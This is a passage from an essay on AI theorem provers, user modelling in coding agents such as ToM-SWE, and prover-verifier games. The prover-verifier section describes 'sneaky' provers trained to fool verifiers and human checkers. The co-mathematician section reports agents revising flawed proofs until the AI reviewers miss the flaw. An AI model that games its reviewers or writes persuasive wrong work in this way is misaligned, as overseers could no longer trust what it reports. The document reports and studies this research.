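is a multiple of $n$ for every positive integer $n$, where the brackets mean rounding down. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 answers per problem, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them. "All integers" fails quickly, because $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 2$ give 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd. The correct answer is the even integers. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

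Even knowing what counts as an answer takes a little knowledge of people. If a problem asks for all numbers with a certain property, the answer "all numbers with this property" is true and trivial to prove, but no judge would give it any marks. Gemini had been shown examples of the kind of answer people expect, and AlphaProof only had to deal with the mathematics.

AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of the three problems it solved, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, so the medal comparison is generous to the AI systems.

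### How close AlphaProof comes to science-only AI

The prover itself has almost no model of the user, because during reinforcement learning its only input is Lean's display and its rewards come only through Lean. It also has little of a self-model beyond its estimate of how many steps a proof still needs.

People wrote the code and mathematics that AlphaProof first learned from, however, and Hubert and colleagues mention that the initial training used "a broad web corpus" that may have included discussions of old competition problems. The network may therefore contain traces of authors, like those Andreas found in his small network, and Hubert and colleagues report no test for them. But reinforcement learning did not reward AlphaProof for developing such traces, and they would be of little use to a system that can only output tactics.

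The pipeline as a whole isn't science-only, because Gemini translated the training problems, guessed answers and wrote variants. Hubinger's STEM AI would train purely on abstract problems, and AlphaProof doesn't meet that condition even without Gemini. It is better described as a prover that needs almost no model of humans, used alongside people and a language model that have one.

Lean limits the harm this surrounding help can do. If Gemini guesses a wrong answer, AlphaProof can't prove it, and a useless variant only wastes computing time. But if somebody mistranslates the problem, AlphaProof can prove the wrong statement, and the kernel will accept the proof.

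### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave a statement from the Formal Conjectures collection to Aristotle, a Lean prover built by the company Harmonic, and Aristotle proved it. The statement was a version of problem 124 on a website that collects questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

The problem is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, the available powers are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, then 1, 4, 16 and so on, then 1, 7, 49 and so on. A sum may use each of them at most once, so 20 can be 16 + 3 + 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is such a sum whenever the bases $d_1, \dots, d_r$ are all at least 3 and satisfy

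$$\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\cdots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\ge 1$$

For 3, 4 and 7 the left side is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

Erdős asked this in two forms. Burr, Erdős and colleagues (1996) posed the harder one in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*. In that form, the sums must work even if every power with an exponent below some chosen value is left out, including all the 1s. The bases must then have no common factor, since even bases, for instance, would give only even sums. Two problem collections published in 1997 contain an easier form that allows all the powers, and Aristotle proved that one.

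The easier form has a short proof. Put all the powers in increasing order and let $N$ be the next one on the list. For each base $d$, the powers below $N$ are $1, d, \dots, d^{m-1}$, where $d^m$ is at least $N$. They add up to $(d^m-1)/(d-1)$, which is at least $(N-1)/(d-1)$. Adding this up over all the bases gives

$$\text{sum of all powers below } N \;\ge\; (N-1)\left(\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\cdots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\right)\;\ge\; N-1$$

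If the earlier powers can make every number up to their total, and that total is at least $N-1$, then including the next power, $N$, leaves no gap. Repeating this step reaches every positive integer. But if the small powers are missing, each base contributes a fixed amount less and the inequality no longer follows, so this argument does not settle the harder form.

*Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) opened a discussion of the result on the Lean community's forum. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, replied that someone who cares about Erdős's problems should first confirm that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, explained that the harder question was still open and compared the solved one to a competition problem.

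The Lean statement mistakenly included an extra assumption, but this did no harm because Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The larger gap was between two questions that Erdős had asked, so this case is less clear-cut than a plain mistranslation. Bloom thought Erdős, who died in 1996, might have meant the harder form and miswritten it, but called this speculation. Bloom took the absence of the easy argument from the 1996 paper as weak evidence that its authors had missed it.

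### The specification as the weak point

AI systems often prove the wrong thing when they work through lists of problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an agent called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Aletheia writes in ordinary language instead of Lean, so people had to check its work. Of the 200 answers they could mark right or wrong, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 addressed the question Erdős intended.

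In most of the other 50, Aletheia had read a technical term in a valid sense, but not the one Bloom's website uses. For problem 75, the website had accurately copied the question from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős's wording was flawed. Lean proofs could have helped weed out the 137 flawed answers, but they would not have separated the 13 from the 50.

The share of misread problems was so high partly because a mistake that makes a problem easier also makes it more likely to be solved. An audit of 100 statements in Formal Conjectures found 14 that didn't match their source, three of which were weaker than intended. If 3% of a collection is weakened, and a prover can solve half of the weakened statements but only 1% of the faithful open problems, about 60% of the prover's proofs will be of weakened statements.

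This also makes provers useful for finding mistakes. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run AlphaProof on the collection's statements, and the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly expose errors in the statements. The maintainers have fixed 291 errors so far, found in this and other ways. AlphaProof doesn't need a model of people to do this, but someone has to read the unexpected proof and recognise that the statement isn't what mathematicians meant.

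That doesn't always take much insight into people. About 83% of the 291 errors belonged to two types in which the original text was clear and the translator got it wrong, so careful reading is enough for those. Others came from conventions the source left unstated or from mistakes in the source. For example, after several attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978, its maintainers had to add conditions to the original question.

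AlphaProof can work without a model of the user because the step that requires knowing what the user wants is writing the formal statement, which happens before the proof search. If a mathematician writes the statement herself, she doesn't have to explain her intent to an AI. If a language model writes it for her, that model needs to represent what she means, even if the prover doesn't. Either way, people have much less to inspect, since they can read just the statement and its definitions while the kernel checks the proof.

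Even a short formal statement can be disputed. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports a dispute over whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and notes that this is not the million-dollar prize problem without a force. But the official text of the prize asks for a proof of any one of four statements, and two of them allow a force. *Formal Conjectures* counts OpenAI's result as establishing those two. The disagreement is partly about what the people who set the prize wanted to know, which a Lean proof cannot settle.

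AlphaFold avoids most of this because its designers specified its basic task once, whereas a theorem prover gets a new specification every time. For every user, AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts where the atoms sit in space. It learned to do this largely from structures that laboratories had already measured. A biologist still has to decide which protein matters and whether its predicted shape answers her question. If she wants to know how a protein moves when a drug binds to it, a single predicted shape may not be enough.

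### General models and mathematics in late 2026

AlphaProof is no longer the state of the art. On a fixed set of 100 statements from Formal Conjectures, it proved 48.7%. Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% in a single attempt without Lean and 68.0% when it could use Lean as a tool. AlphaProof ran without its problem-specific training, so the comparison understates what it can do. Other specialised provers have also overtaken it. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

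General models have also produced new mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified the argument. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. According to Liu, about half were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three and revised fourteen. He also lists a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on 20 November as a Lean file of reportedly 17 million lines. The claim needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

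Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) collects 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, leaving 51 open. A model's answer counts as a solution only if it is a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation.

The lead of general models doesn't show that knowing about people makes a system better at mathematics. Claude Opus 5 did worse than AlphaProof without Lean, and overtook it only when it could use Lean, a proof checker that contains no information about people. Google's general model Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 22.2% alone and 66.0% when combined with AlphaProof. But the results do bear on a question Hubinger left open in 2020, whether a leading team could train only on science and keep its lead. A team that wants the strongest prover today would probably start from a general model, which has learned about people from its training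 text.

General models are also taking over some of the specification work. People wrote the early entries in Formal Conjectures by hand, but most recent contributors use AI tools, and human reviewers must approve the results. Those reviewers are in the same position as the transit inspectors, because the system that drafted a statement may have learned a lot about what they expect to see.

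## ToM-SWE: inferring what a user wants from a vague instruction

AlphaProof starts work after somebody has written down exactly what to prove. People who use a coding assistant seldom write anything so exact, and neither do most scientists. A request like "implement a web scraper" doesn't say which software library to use or how to handle errors, so the assistant has to fill in the rest. ToM-SWE, the coding assistant by Zhou and colleagues that keeps notes on its user, offers a test of how much a user model helps with this. (ToM stands for theory of mind and SWE for software engineering.)

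### The same words from two researchers

The reason to expect a user model to help lies in the rule, given earlier, for inferring a person's goal. With an instruction $i$ as the only evidence for a goal $g$, it becomes

$$P(g \mid i) \propto P(i \mid g)\, P(g)$$

$P(g)$ is how likely the goal was before she wrote anything, and $P(i \mid g)$ is a model of how she talks.

Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, each type "check that the result holds up". They could want the same analysis rerun with different statistical settings, or they could want it repeated on new data. Both goals are equally likely beforehand. Ana uses these words 80% of the time when she wants new settings and 20% of the time when she wants new data. For Ben the figures are 30% and 60%. (Ben's don't add up to 100% because he has other ways of asking for each.) The probability that they want new settings is then

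$$\text{Ana: } \frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2} = 0.80 \qquad\qquad \text{Ben: } \frac{0.3}{0.3+0.6} \approx 0.33$$

So the assistant should change the settings for Ana and find new data for Ben, even though they typed the same thing. If it can't tell them apart, and they make the same number of requests, its best policy is to change the settings for both, which is right 58% of the time. Knowing who is asking raises that to 74%.

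Information about a person can also change $P(g)$. If Ana has spent the week collecting a second dataset, new data might be 90% likely before she types anything. The same words from her would then probably mean new data (69%).

An assistant can learn someone's habits of speech from its own mistakes. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with a simulated teacher and learner and three blocks, one red, one plain blue and one striped blue. The teacher could name only one feature of each block, so "put the red block next to the blue one" could describe two goals. The learner guessed the goal and restated it in other words, and the teacher told it whether it had understood. After a wrong guess, some learners lowered their estimate of how likely the teacher was to use that instruction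 for the goal they had guessed. These learners misunderstood less often over time, while learners with a fixed model of language did not improve. Only the adapting learners could make use of a teacher's habit of naming colours or textures. However, the experiment used only three goals and an artificial teacher, which makes it close to the easiest version of the problem.

### A game in which only the human knows the goal

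Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalise this kind of inference as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them down by watching what the human does. They prove that the two can play optimally even if the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state of the world and its current belief about the human's reward. That belief is a user model, and in this game it is all the robot needs to remember about the past.

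The human has a reason to teach the robot, even if she gives up a little to do so. In one example, she makes two items of office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two paperclips. A robot that takes this choice at face value would conclude that she clearly prefers paperclips and make 90, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.04, but the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. Both players do better if the robot expects her to teach. The robot can also ask her a question, which counts as another move in the game.

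Solving the game exactly is usually too hard. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) makes it manageable by assuming a fixed model of the human. In this model, she plans for both players, acts roughly rationally and puts a few of the planned actions into words. When she asks for "the red key" and there are several, a language model estimates how likely those words are under each plan she might have, and the system combines these estimates with evidence from her movements. The system inferred goals much more accurately than the general model GPT-4V did, and its guesses were close to those of human raters.

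Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' system also needs a small self-model. If it treats its own inaction as evidence about the user, it can infer from having done nothing that she wants something that needs no help. They prevent this by having it learn only from her actions and words, not its own.

The 2016 theory assumes that the human is rational. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes that assumption but still assumes that the human knows exactly what she wants. This second assumption seems to fit research less well than office supplies. Wen and colleagues point out that people who use research agents may not yet understand their own information needs. If a scientist hasn't settled on a goal, an assistant can't infer it from her words, however well it knows her.

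### How ToM-SWE keeps track of a developer

In ToM-SWE, one agent writes and tests code while a separate user-modelling agent keeps notes on three levels: past sessions, an analysis of each session, and an overall profile of the developer. The analyses record what the developer intended, what she seemed to prefer and how she felt. An example profile describes a senior backend developer who likes concise answers, wants to be asked questions at the start, and always adds type annotations (labels for the kind of data each part of a program handles).

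During a session, the coding agent can consult the user-modelling agent at any time by sending it a question and the conversation so far. The user-modelling agent already has the overall profile and can search older records, but by default it can take only three search steps before answering. It then returns suggestions and a confidence score. For the web scraper, it might report which of two Python libraries the developer has chosen before. After the session, the user-modelling agent analyses the conversation and updates the profile.

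In ToM-SWE, a language model reads notes about a developer and writes advice without calculating the probabilities in the formula. The formula describes what good advice would have to take into account. Most of the notes are about what the developer tends to want, which belongs in $P(g)$. Notes on how she phrases requests and answers questions are closer to $P(i \mid g)$.

### What the experiments measured

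Zhou and colleagues tested ToM-SWE on 500 real software problems from SWE-bench, a standard benchmark in which an agent succeeds if its code passes prewritten tests. They replaced the full problem descriptions with vague requests and used GPT-5 to simulate the user. In a version of the test without user history, ToM-SWE solved 63.4% of the problems with Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding agent, compared with 51.9% for the same agent working alone.

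The other version gave each simulated user a history of earlier sessions. Zhou and colleagues built 15 user profiles from 453 sessions that developers had agreed to share. Each profile had an interaction style, a set of coding preferences and 20 earlier sessions, whose messages GPT-5 rewrote to fit the profile. ToM-SWE solved 59.7% of these tasks, while the coding agent alone solved 18.1%. The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5% instead, but the abstract presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 gives the higher figures. The gap is more than 40 percentage points in both pairs.

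With the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the coding agent's score fell from 18.7% to 14.4% when it could search the raw records of past sessions but had no partner. In a preliminary run on 100 tasks, a single agent that had to do both jobs with Claude Sonnet 4 solved 27%. Zhou and colleagues think that long histories distract an agent from the code and must first be turned into definite constraints.

It is less clear what the user model contributed to the 40 points. The tests are the same whichever simulated developer makes the request, so knowing her favourite library or branch name shouldn't help the code pass. The past sessions come from the developers' own projects, so they probably don't contain the missing details of a SWE-bench problem. The simulated user does have those details, because GPT-5, which plays the user, sees the full problem description and its hints.

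Getting the details out of the user is harder. One profile instructs GPT-5 to ignore any question asked after work has begun and, if it receives several questions at once, usually to answer only the first, in under 15 words. An agent that knows this will ask its most important question first, before starting work. One simulated user praised ToM-SWE because it "asked for all key details up front". A large part of the gain most plausibly came from knowing how to question each user.

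Some of the gain may also come from simply having a second agent think about the request. ToM-SWE gained 11.5 points even on tasks with no history to learn from. Testing the second agent with no profile, or with another user's, would help separate these effects.

### Simulated users and real developers

The test also depends on how closely GPT-5 resembles a person. In a later study with the same lead author, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators played customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, which made the agent look more successful than it was with real people. They gave complete information at the start, rarely seemed unsure and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. On a scale of resemblance to human users, GPT-5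 scored 72.4, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

The ToM-SWE profiles correct for some of this by making simulated users curt or unresponsive. But even a curt simulator has the full problem description, which gives it information a real user often wouldn't have, such as what a good fix requires. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may be too knowledgeable and compliant. They compared 30 of its satisfaction scores with human ratings and found a close match.

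A simulator can also be biased towards one agent. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), three existing sets of checks did not detect a simulator that gave more favourable feedback to a chosen agent, even though the bias changed the agents' scores and rankings. In the ToM-SWE study, prewritten tests protect the success rates from biased feedback, but not the satisfaction scores.

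For three weeks, 17 professional developers also used ToM-SWE on their own work. Over 209 sessions it made 174 suggestions, and the developers accepted 74% unchanged and another 12% with changes. It did worst when a request gave it almost no information. Its confidence scores were typically 90 to 95% for successful suggestions and often lower, around 70%, for failures.

The study had no control group, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that ToM-SWE made anyone more productive. The 86% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many suggestions the developers would have accepted from an agent with no profile of them. Two of the quoted suggestions, to add tests for a new function and to keep edits minimal, would suit many developers. The study does show that professionals found most of the advice acceptable in their own work, which the simulations couldn't.

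Software also suits user models well, because a developer who wants type annotations in one task will want them in the next. A scientist's next question may be about another population or method, so a record of past preferences may not supply the scope or technical terms that research agents most often miss.

### Asking the user instead

An assistant that asks Ben what he means doesn't have to guess from its knowledge of how he talks. If he answers willingly and clearly, the argument for a user model is much weaker.

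Current agents are poor at this, although they can learn. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks. Annotators had removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each. One database task, for example, was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. Agents could question a simulated colleague, which supplied a missing fact only when asked about it. Leading models of early 2026 solved 75 to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the facts, but only 4 to 24% when they had to decide what to ask.

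Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward a smaller model for asking relevant questions and identifying missing information. It improved at both and solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on. The simulated colleague had no personality and gave the same answer however the model phrased a relevant question. So an agent can learn to notice what is missing from a task without a model of any particular user.

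Agents discovered most of the gaps in these tasks only after they had started work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. An agent therefore can't always ask everything at the start, when some of the ToM-SWE users are willing to answer.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person who supervises several agents and answers their questions from a queue. An agent can search for the missing information, carry on with work that doesn't depend on it, or ask her. Giving agents more work they can do while waiting can make them ask sooner, which puts more demand on her.

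Ana and Ben show how a user model helps an agent decide whether to ask. Suppose answering a question is a quarter as much trouble for them as a wrong guess. The agent's guesses are wrong 20% of the time for Ana and 33% for Ben, so it should go ahead without asking Ana but check with Ben. An agent that can't tell them apart has a 42% chance of guessing wrong, so it interrupts them both.

There is less evidence on asking questions for research agents. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran an agent based on GPT-5 mini on ten tasks that each went from an idea to a finished report. When it could not ask the user questions, it scored 0.39. When it could ask and was encouraged to, it asked one question across all ten tasks and scored 0.36. When its instructions required a question before every action, it asked 92 and scored 0.24. The only reply it ever received was an automatic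 message telling it to continue, so the experiment did not test whether a scientist's answers would have helped. The agent hardly ever asked unless forced to, and having to ask questions that nobody answered lowered its score.

Stating an assumption and carrying on is no substitute for an answer from the user. In three of four conditions in experiments by Wen and colleagues, vague questions lowered the quality of research agents' answers more when the agents stated an assumption than when they noticed nothing missing. This may be because agents mainly notice serious gaps, which are the ones they most need to ask about.

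Scientists can also correct an assistant's drafts, which doesn't require the assistant to ask good questions or have a good model of the user. Emami and colleagues describe a complexity theorist who had Gemini 3 Pro write up a theorem over eight rounds of prompts. The theorist noticed that the draft left out relevant earlier work and corrected a false assumption in one of the steps. A less expert user might have accepted the draft. Of the 19 systems for AI-driven science they classify, seven take human feedback only on the finished output. One of the 19, EvoScientist, keeps a memory of its user's preferences across sessions, as ToM-SWE does.

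An assistant could replace most of its user model with questions if the scientist it works with is patient and knows what she wants. The ToM-SWE results suggest that questions replace much less of the model when users answer one question and then stop.

### A user model that can be taken out

ToM-SWE's written notes have a safety advantage regardless of its scores, because the developer they describe can read or delete the files. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the files could stay on her computer while the coding agent runs elsewhere. She could also switch off the second agent, though she would lose whatever it adds to the success rate.

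This would help the inspectors in Kumar and Garrabrant's argument. They could run the coding agent on the same task with and without the profile and compare the results. If the code is equally good and only the explanation has become more appealing, they should give the explanation less weight.

But deleting the files removes only the user model. Both agents are general language models (both Claude Sonnet 4 in the main comparison), and they keep the human model they acquired in training. This general knowledge seems to matter. When Zhou and colleagues used the much smaller GPT-5 nano for the user-modelling agent, the success rate in a sample of 100 tasks was 38%, even though it could draw on the same past sessions. The coding agent also reads the current conversation, and it may form a representation of the user in its own network that isn't stored in any file.

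In ToM-SWE, the user-modelling agent sends advice to the coding agent as free text. The same message can include "use this library" and "she gets impatient with long explanations", although only the library affects the code. A stricter design would have the user-modelling agent talk to the person and write a specification, which would be the only thing the solver received. The solver could then be a narrow system with little information about people. AlphaProof already works roughly like this. People and Gemini write the formal statements it tries to prove, so it can prove the wrong theorem if a statement is wrongly specified.

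The two kinds of information also carry different risks. A record of when a developer is frustrated, overwhelmed or unwilling to read further would be much more useful to someone who wanted to manipulate her than a list of her preferred libraries. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that user models could be used for manipulation or surveillance, and recommend getting users' consent, telling them what the system stores, keeping the data only briefly and deleting it on request.

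One result from Zhou and colleagues shows how a user model can raise approval without raising success. They measured how often an agent failed the task but still left the simulated user highly satisfied. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 21.5% for ToM-SWE and 8.8% for the coding agent alone. They treat a higher rate as better. After reading 44 of these failures, they concluded that the simulated users were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication, and had not been misled about the outcome. That is reassuring about those cases, and satisfaction still tracked success fairly closely overall. But if a developer trained such a system on user satisfaction instead of test results, the training would reward failures that users liked.

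## Prover-verifier games: making a solution readable to people

ToM-SWE's simulated users liked clear communication even when the code had failed. A research assistant also has to explain its work clearly. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a language model to write more legible solutions, meaning ones that a person can check more easily and accurately by reading them. They did this without using human judgements as the reward or telling the model anything about particular readers, though it seems hard to explain work clearly without some idea of the reader.

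### Training a writer against a weak checker

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses school mathematics problems with known answers. One language model, the prover, writes a solution. A much smaller model, the verifier, reads it and scores how likely it is to be correct. The verifier was pre-trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The game comes from Anil and colleagues, who tried it on toy problems in 2021.

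Ideally, the prover and verifier would be complete and sound. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one the prover produced to fool it. No neural network will achieve either property perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues aimed for approximate versions.

In each round of training, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Then reinforcement learning trains the prover, whose prompt randomly assigns it one of two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it should write convincing solutions that are wrong. The sneaky prompt describes the flaw as a "study aid" and warns against making it obvious. The sneaky solutions are added to the verifier's training data for the next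 round, so tricks that fooled the verifier once tend to stop working.

The reward depends on $V'$, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role, with the solution itself included in the average:

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

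Suppose three attempts score 3, 1 and −1. The average is 1, so the most convincing attempt earns 2 if it fits the role and −2 if it doesn't. The other two earn −1, even if they are correct and the role is helpful. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the training went worse. They suspect that solutions written in the two roles came to differ in style, so the verifier could recognise the style instead of finding the mistake.

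Finally, 75 people made about 16,000 judgements of solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each. OpenAI paid them for finishing the task and didn't tell them whether they had judged correctly.

### What happened to human accuracy

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible. People judged them more slowly and less accurately. OpenAI says people made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions.

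When training included the verifier, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those from the model before any of this training, and the prover solved many more problems than that model. But it improved only half as much as it had when trained for correctness alone. It solved about 60% of the benchmark problems instead of 80%, a loss known as the legibility tax.

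The starting model had already learned from people's derivations, which is presumably why its solutions were readable. So the training may have done more to preserve a human way of writing than to create one.

The sneaky solutions also changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three to get Shawna's, then correctly multiplies by five to get the father's, making him 75 instead of 45. People found sneaky solutions harder to catch in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with only ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month. They may have missed more because they were tired, although practice should have helped them.

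In another variant, the prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. With enough training, it usually learned to write convincing wrong answers. New verifiers trained on these answers were more robust, but people did not judge the resulting solutions significantly better (again in the flawed pilot). Known answers therefore seem to matter a lot, and a scientist working on an open question doesn't have them.

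The choice of verifier matters too. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, the prover produced repetitive nonsense, and when the two were the same size, legibility was poor. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have fixed both problems. A small language model can plausibly stand in for a hurried person checking arithmetic, but it is much less clear what could stand in for a specialist in topology.

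### Writing for a stand-in

The prover had no user model. Its prompt was, in effect, an instruction to maximise "the user's" understanding, but it didn't specify who the user was, and each solution was the same no matter who judged it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a system can make simple solutions checkable without representing a particular person.

It is weaker evidence that a system can do so without a model of people. Both networks had learned from text that people wrote, and the prover then learned what a small network trained on such text accepts. If people tend to accept the same things, the prover has acquired a limited model of people from that network. This matters for Kumar and Garrabrant's inspectors, who might hope to keep a system from learning their blind spots by staying out of its training. Training against the small network makes helpful solutions easier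 for people to check, but it may also make sneaky solutions better at fooling them.

Later work has changed the verifier more than the prover. Hammond and Adam-Day (*Neural Interactive Proofs*, 2025) train models on several protocols and show that the one Kirchner and colleagues took from Anil has important theoretical limitations. Amit and colleagues (*Self-Proving Models*, 2025) replace the learned verifier with a fixed procedure that queries the model about each answer and, like Lean, has no learned preference for certain explanations that a prover could exploit.

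*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) returns to a human verifier, who can make mistakes as she reviews an answer from a model that has finished training. This is closer to a scientist reading a report, but the theory is still about whether she accepts the right answers, and she can do that without learning much from them.

### What a specialist can skip

By the fifth round, the helpful prover was restating each fact in the problem about Shawna's father before using it. This helps someone who has 45 seconds to find a mistake. A mathematician would prefer "3 × 3 × 5 = 45". Almost every line of a research paper involves the same choice about what to leave out.

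An example with invented numbers shows when a user model helps with that choice. Suppose a proof has 600 steps and a specialist already knows half of them. She needs a minute to read a step, but 20 minutes to reconstruct an omitted step she doesn't know. An author who has no idea which steps she knows should include them all, because an omitted step would take her 10 minutes on average. Omitting a step saves time only if the author is more than 95% sure that she knows it. Reading the full proof takes her ten hours, but an author who knew exactly which steps she knows could omit those and reduce her reading time to five hours.

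But the author could put each step under a heading and let her open the ones she needs. If each heading takes six seconds to read, she finishes in six hours, without the author learning anything about her. This only works if she can tell from a heading whether she already knows the step, which a specialist often can and a newcomer often can't.

Kirchner and colleagues did not tailor solutions to the person judging them, so their results can't show how much tailoring would add. To test this directly, researchers could write explanations for readers with different levels of expertise, then swap some of the explanations between groups and measure how much worse each group does.

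### How the AI co-mathematician reports to its user

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that leaves many of these choices to the reader. A coordinating agent talks to the mathematician and passes work to other agents, all of which run on standard Gemini models.

In their example, a mathematician uploads a paper on the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. She wants upper bounds for some variants. The coordinator replies that two variants are still open and asks whether she wants to work on one or both. It also asks whether she wants to prove that a known lower bound is the best possible or would be happy with any new upper bound. It then drafts the project's goals, and she corrects the wording and approves them before the other agents start.

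The agents report in a "working paper" with margin notes that give the source of a claim or mark a part that needs closer checking. By default, the mathematician sees the main line of the work, but she can open any agent's files. If the agents get stuck, the coordinator asks her for ideas. Zheng and colleagues describe no stored profile of the user, so the system's information about her seems to come mostly from the conversation and the documents she supplies.

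The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question in group theory. One agent wrote a proof, and a reviewing agent found a gap in it. Lackenby read both the proof and the criticism, liked the strategy and realised he knew how to fill the gap. A reader from another field would probably have seen only a failed proof. The system didn't need to predict what Lackenby knew, because it showed him the failure. He concluded that it works best for users who know the area, but that is one expert's remark, and other early users found the system less useful.

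The conversation with the user matters less when the problem is already specified. The developers turned off the goal-setting conversation for a test on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with definite answers. The system still solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), compared with 19% for the underlying Gemini model, though it used more computing power.

The system also has its own version of the sneaky prover. A report counts as finished only when every AI reviewer approves it. An agent that can't repair a flawed argument sometimes keeps revising it until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw. Zheng and colleagues call this "reviewer-pleasing bias" and say it is relatively rare. Nobody had prompted the agents to deceive or given them special training, so repeated attempts to pass a review can be enough to produce it.

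### What mathematicians said about the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave readers much less help with the manuscripts it released on 6 October 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of them. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that about 300 results had machine-checked proofs.

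Many mathematicians were impressed by the results but unhappy with the writing. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), an academic describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems on the list and tried to read the paper. He said if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Peter Woit of Columbia University, in the blog post *Slopocalypse*, called the collection a disorganised mess and suggested OpenAI should have tried far fewer problems and learned to produce readable write-ups.

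Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the release's result on the Riemann zeta function would receive an instant Fields Medal, as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports. The paper on that result was also an exception because people had edited it for readability.

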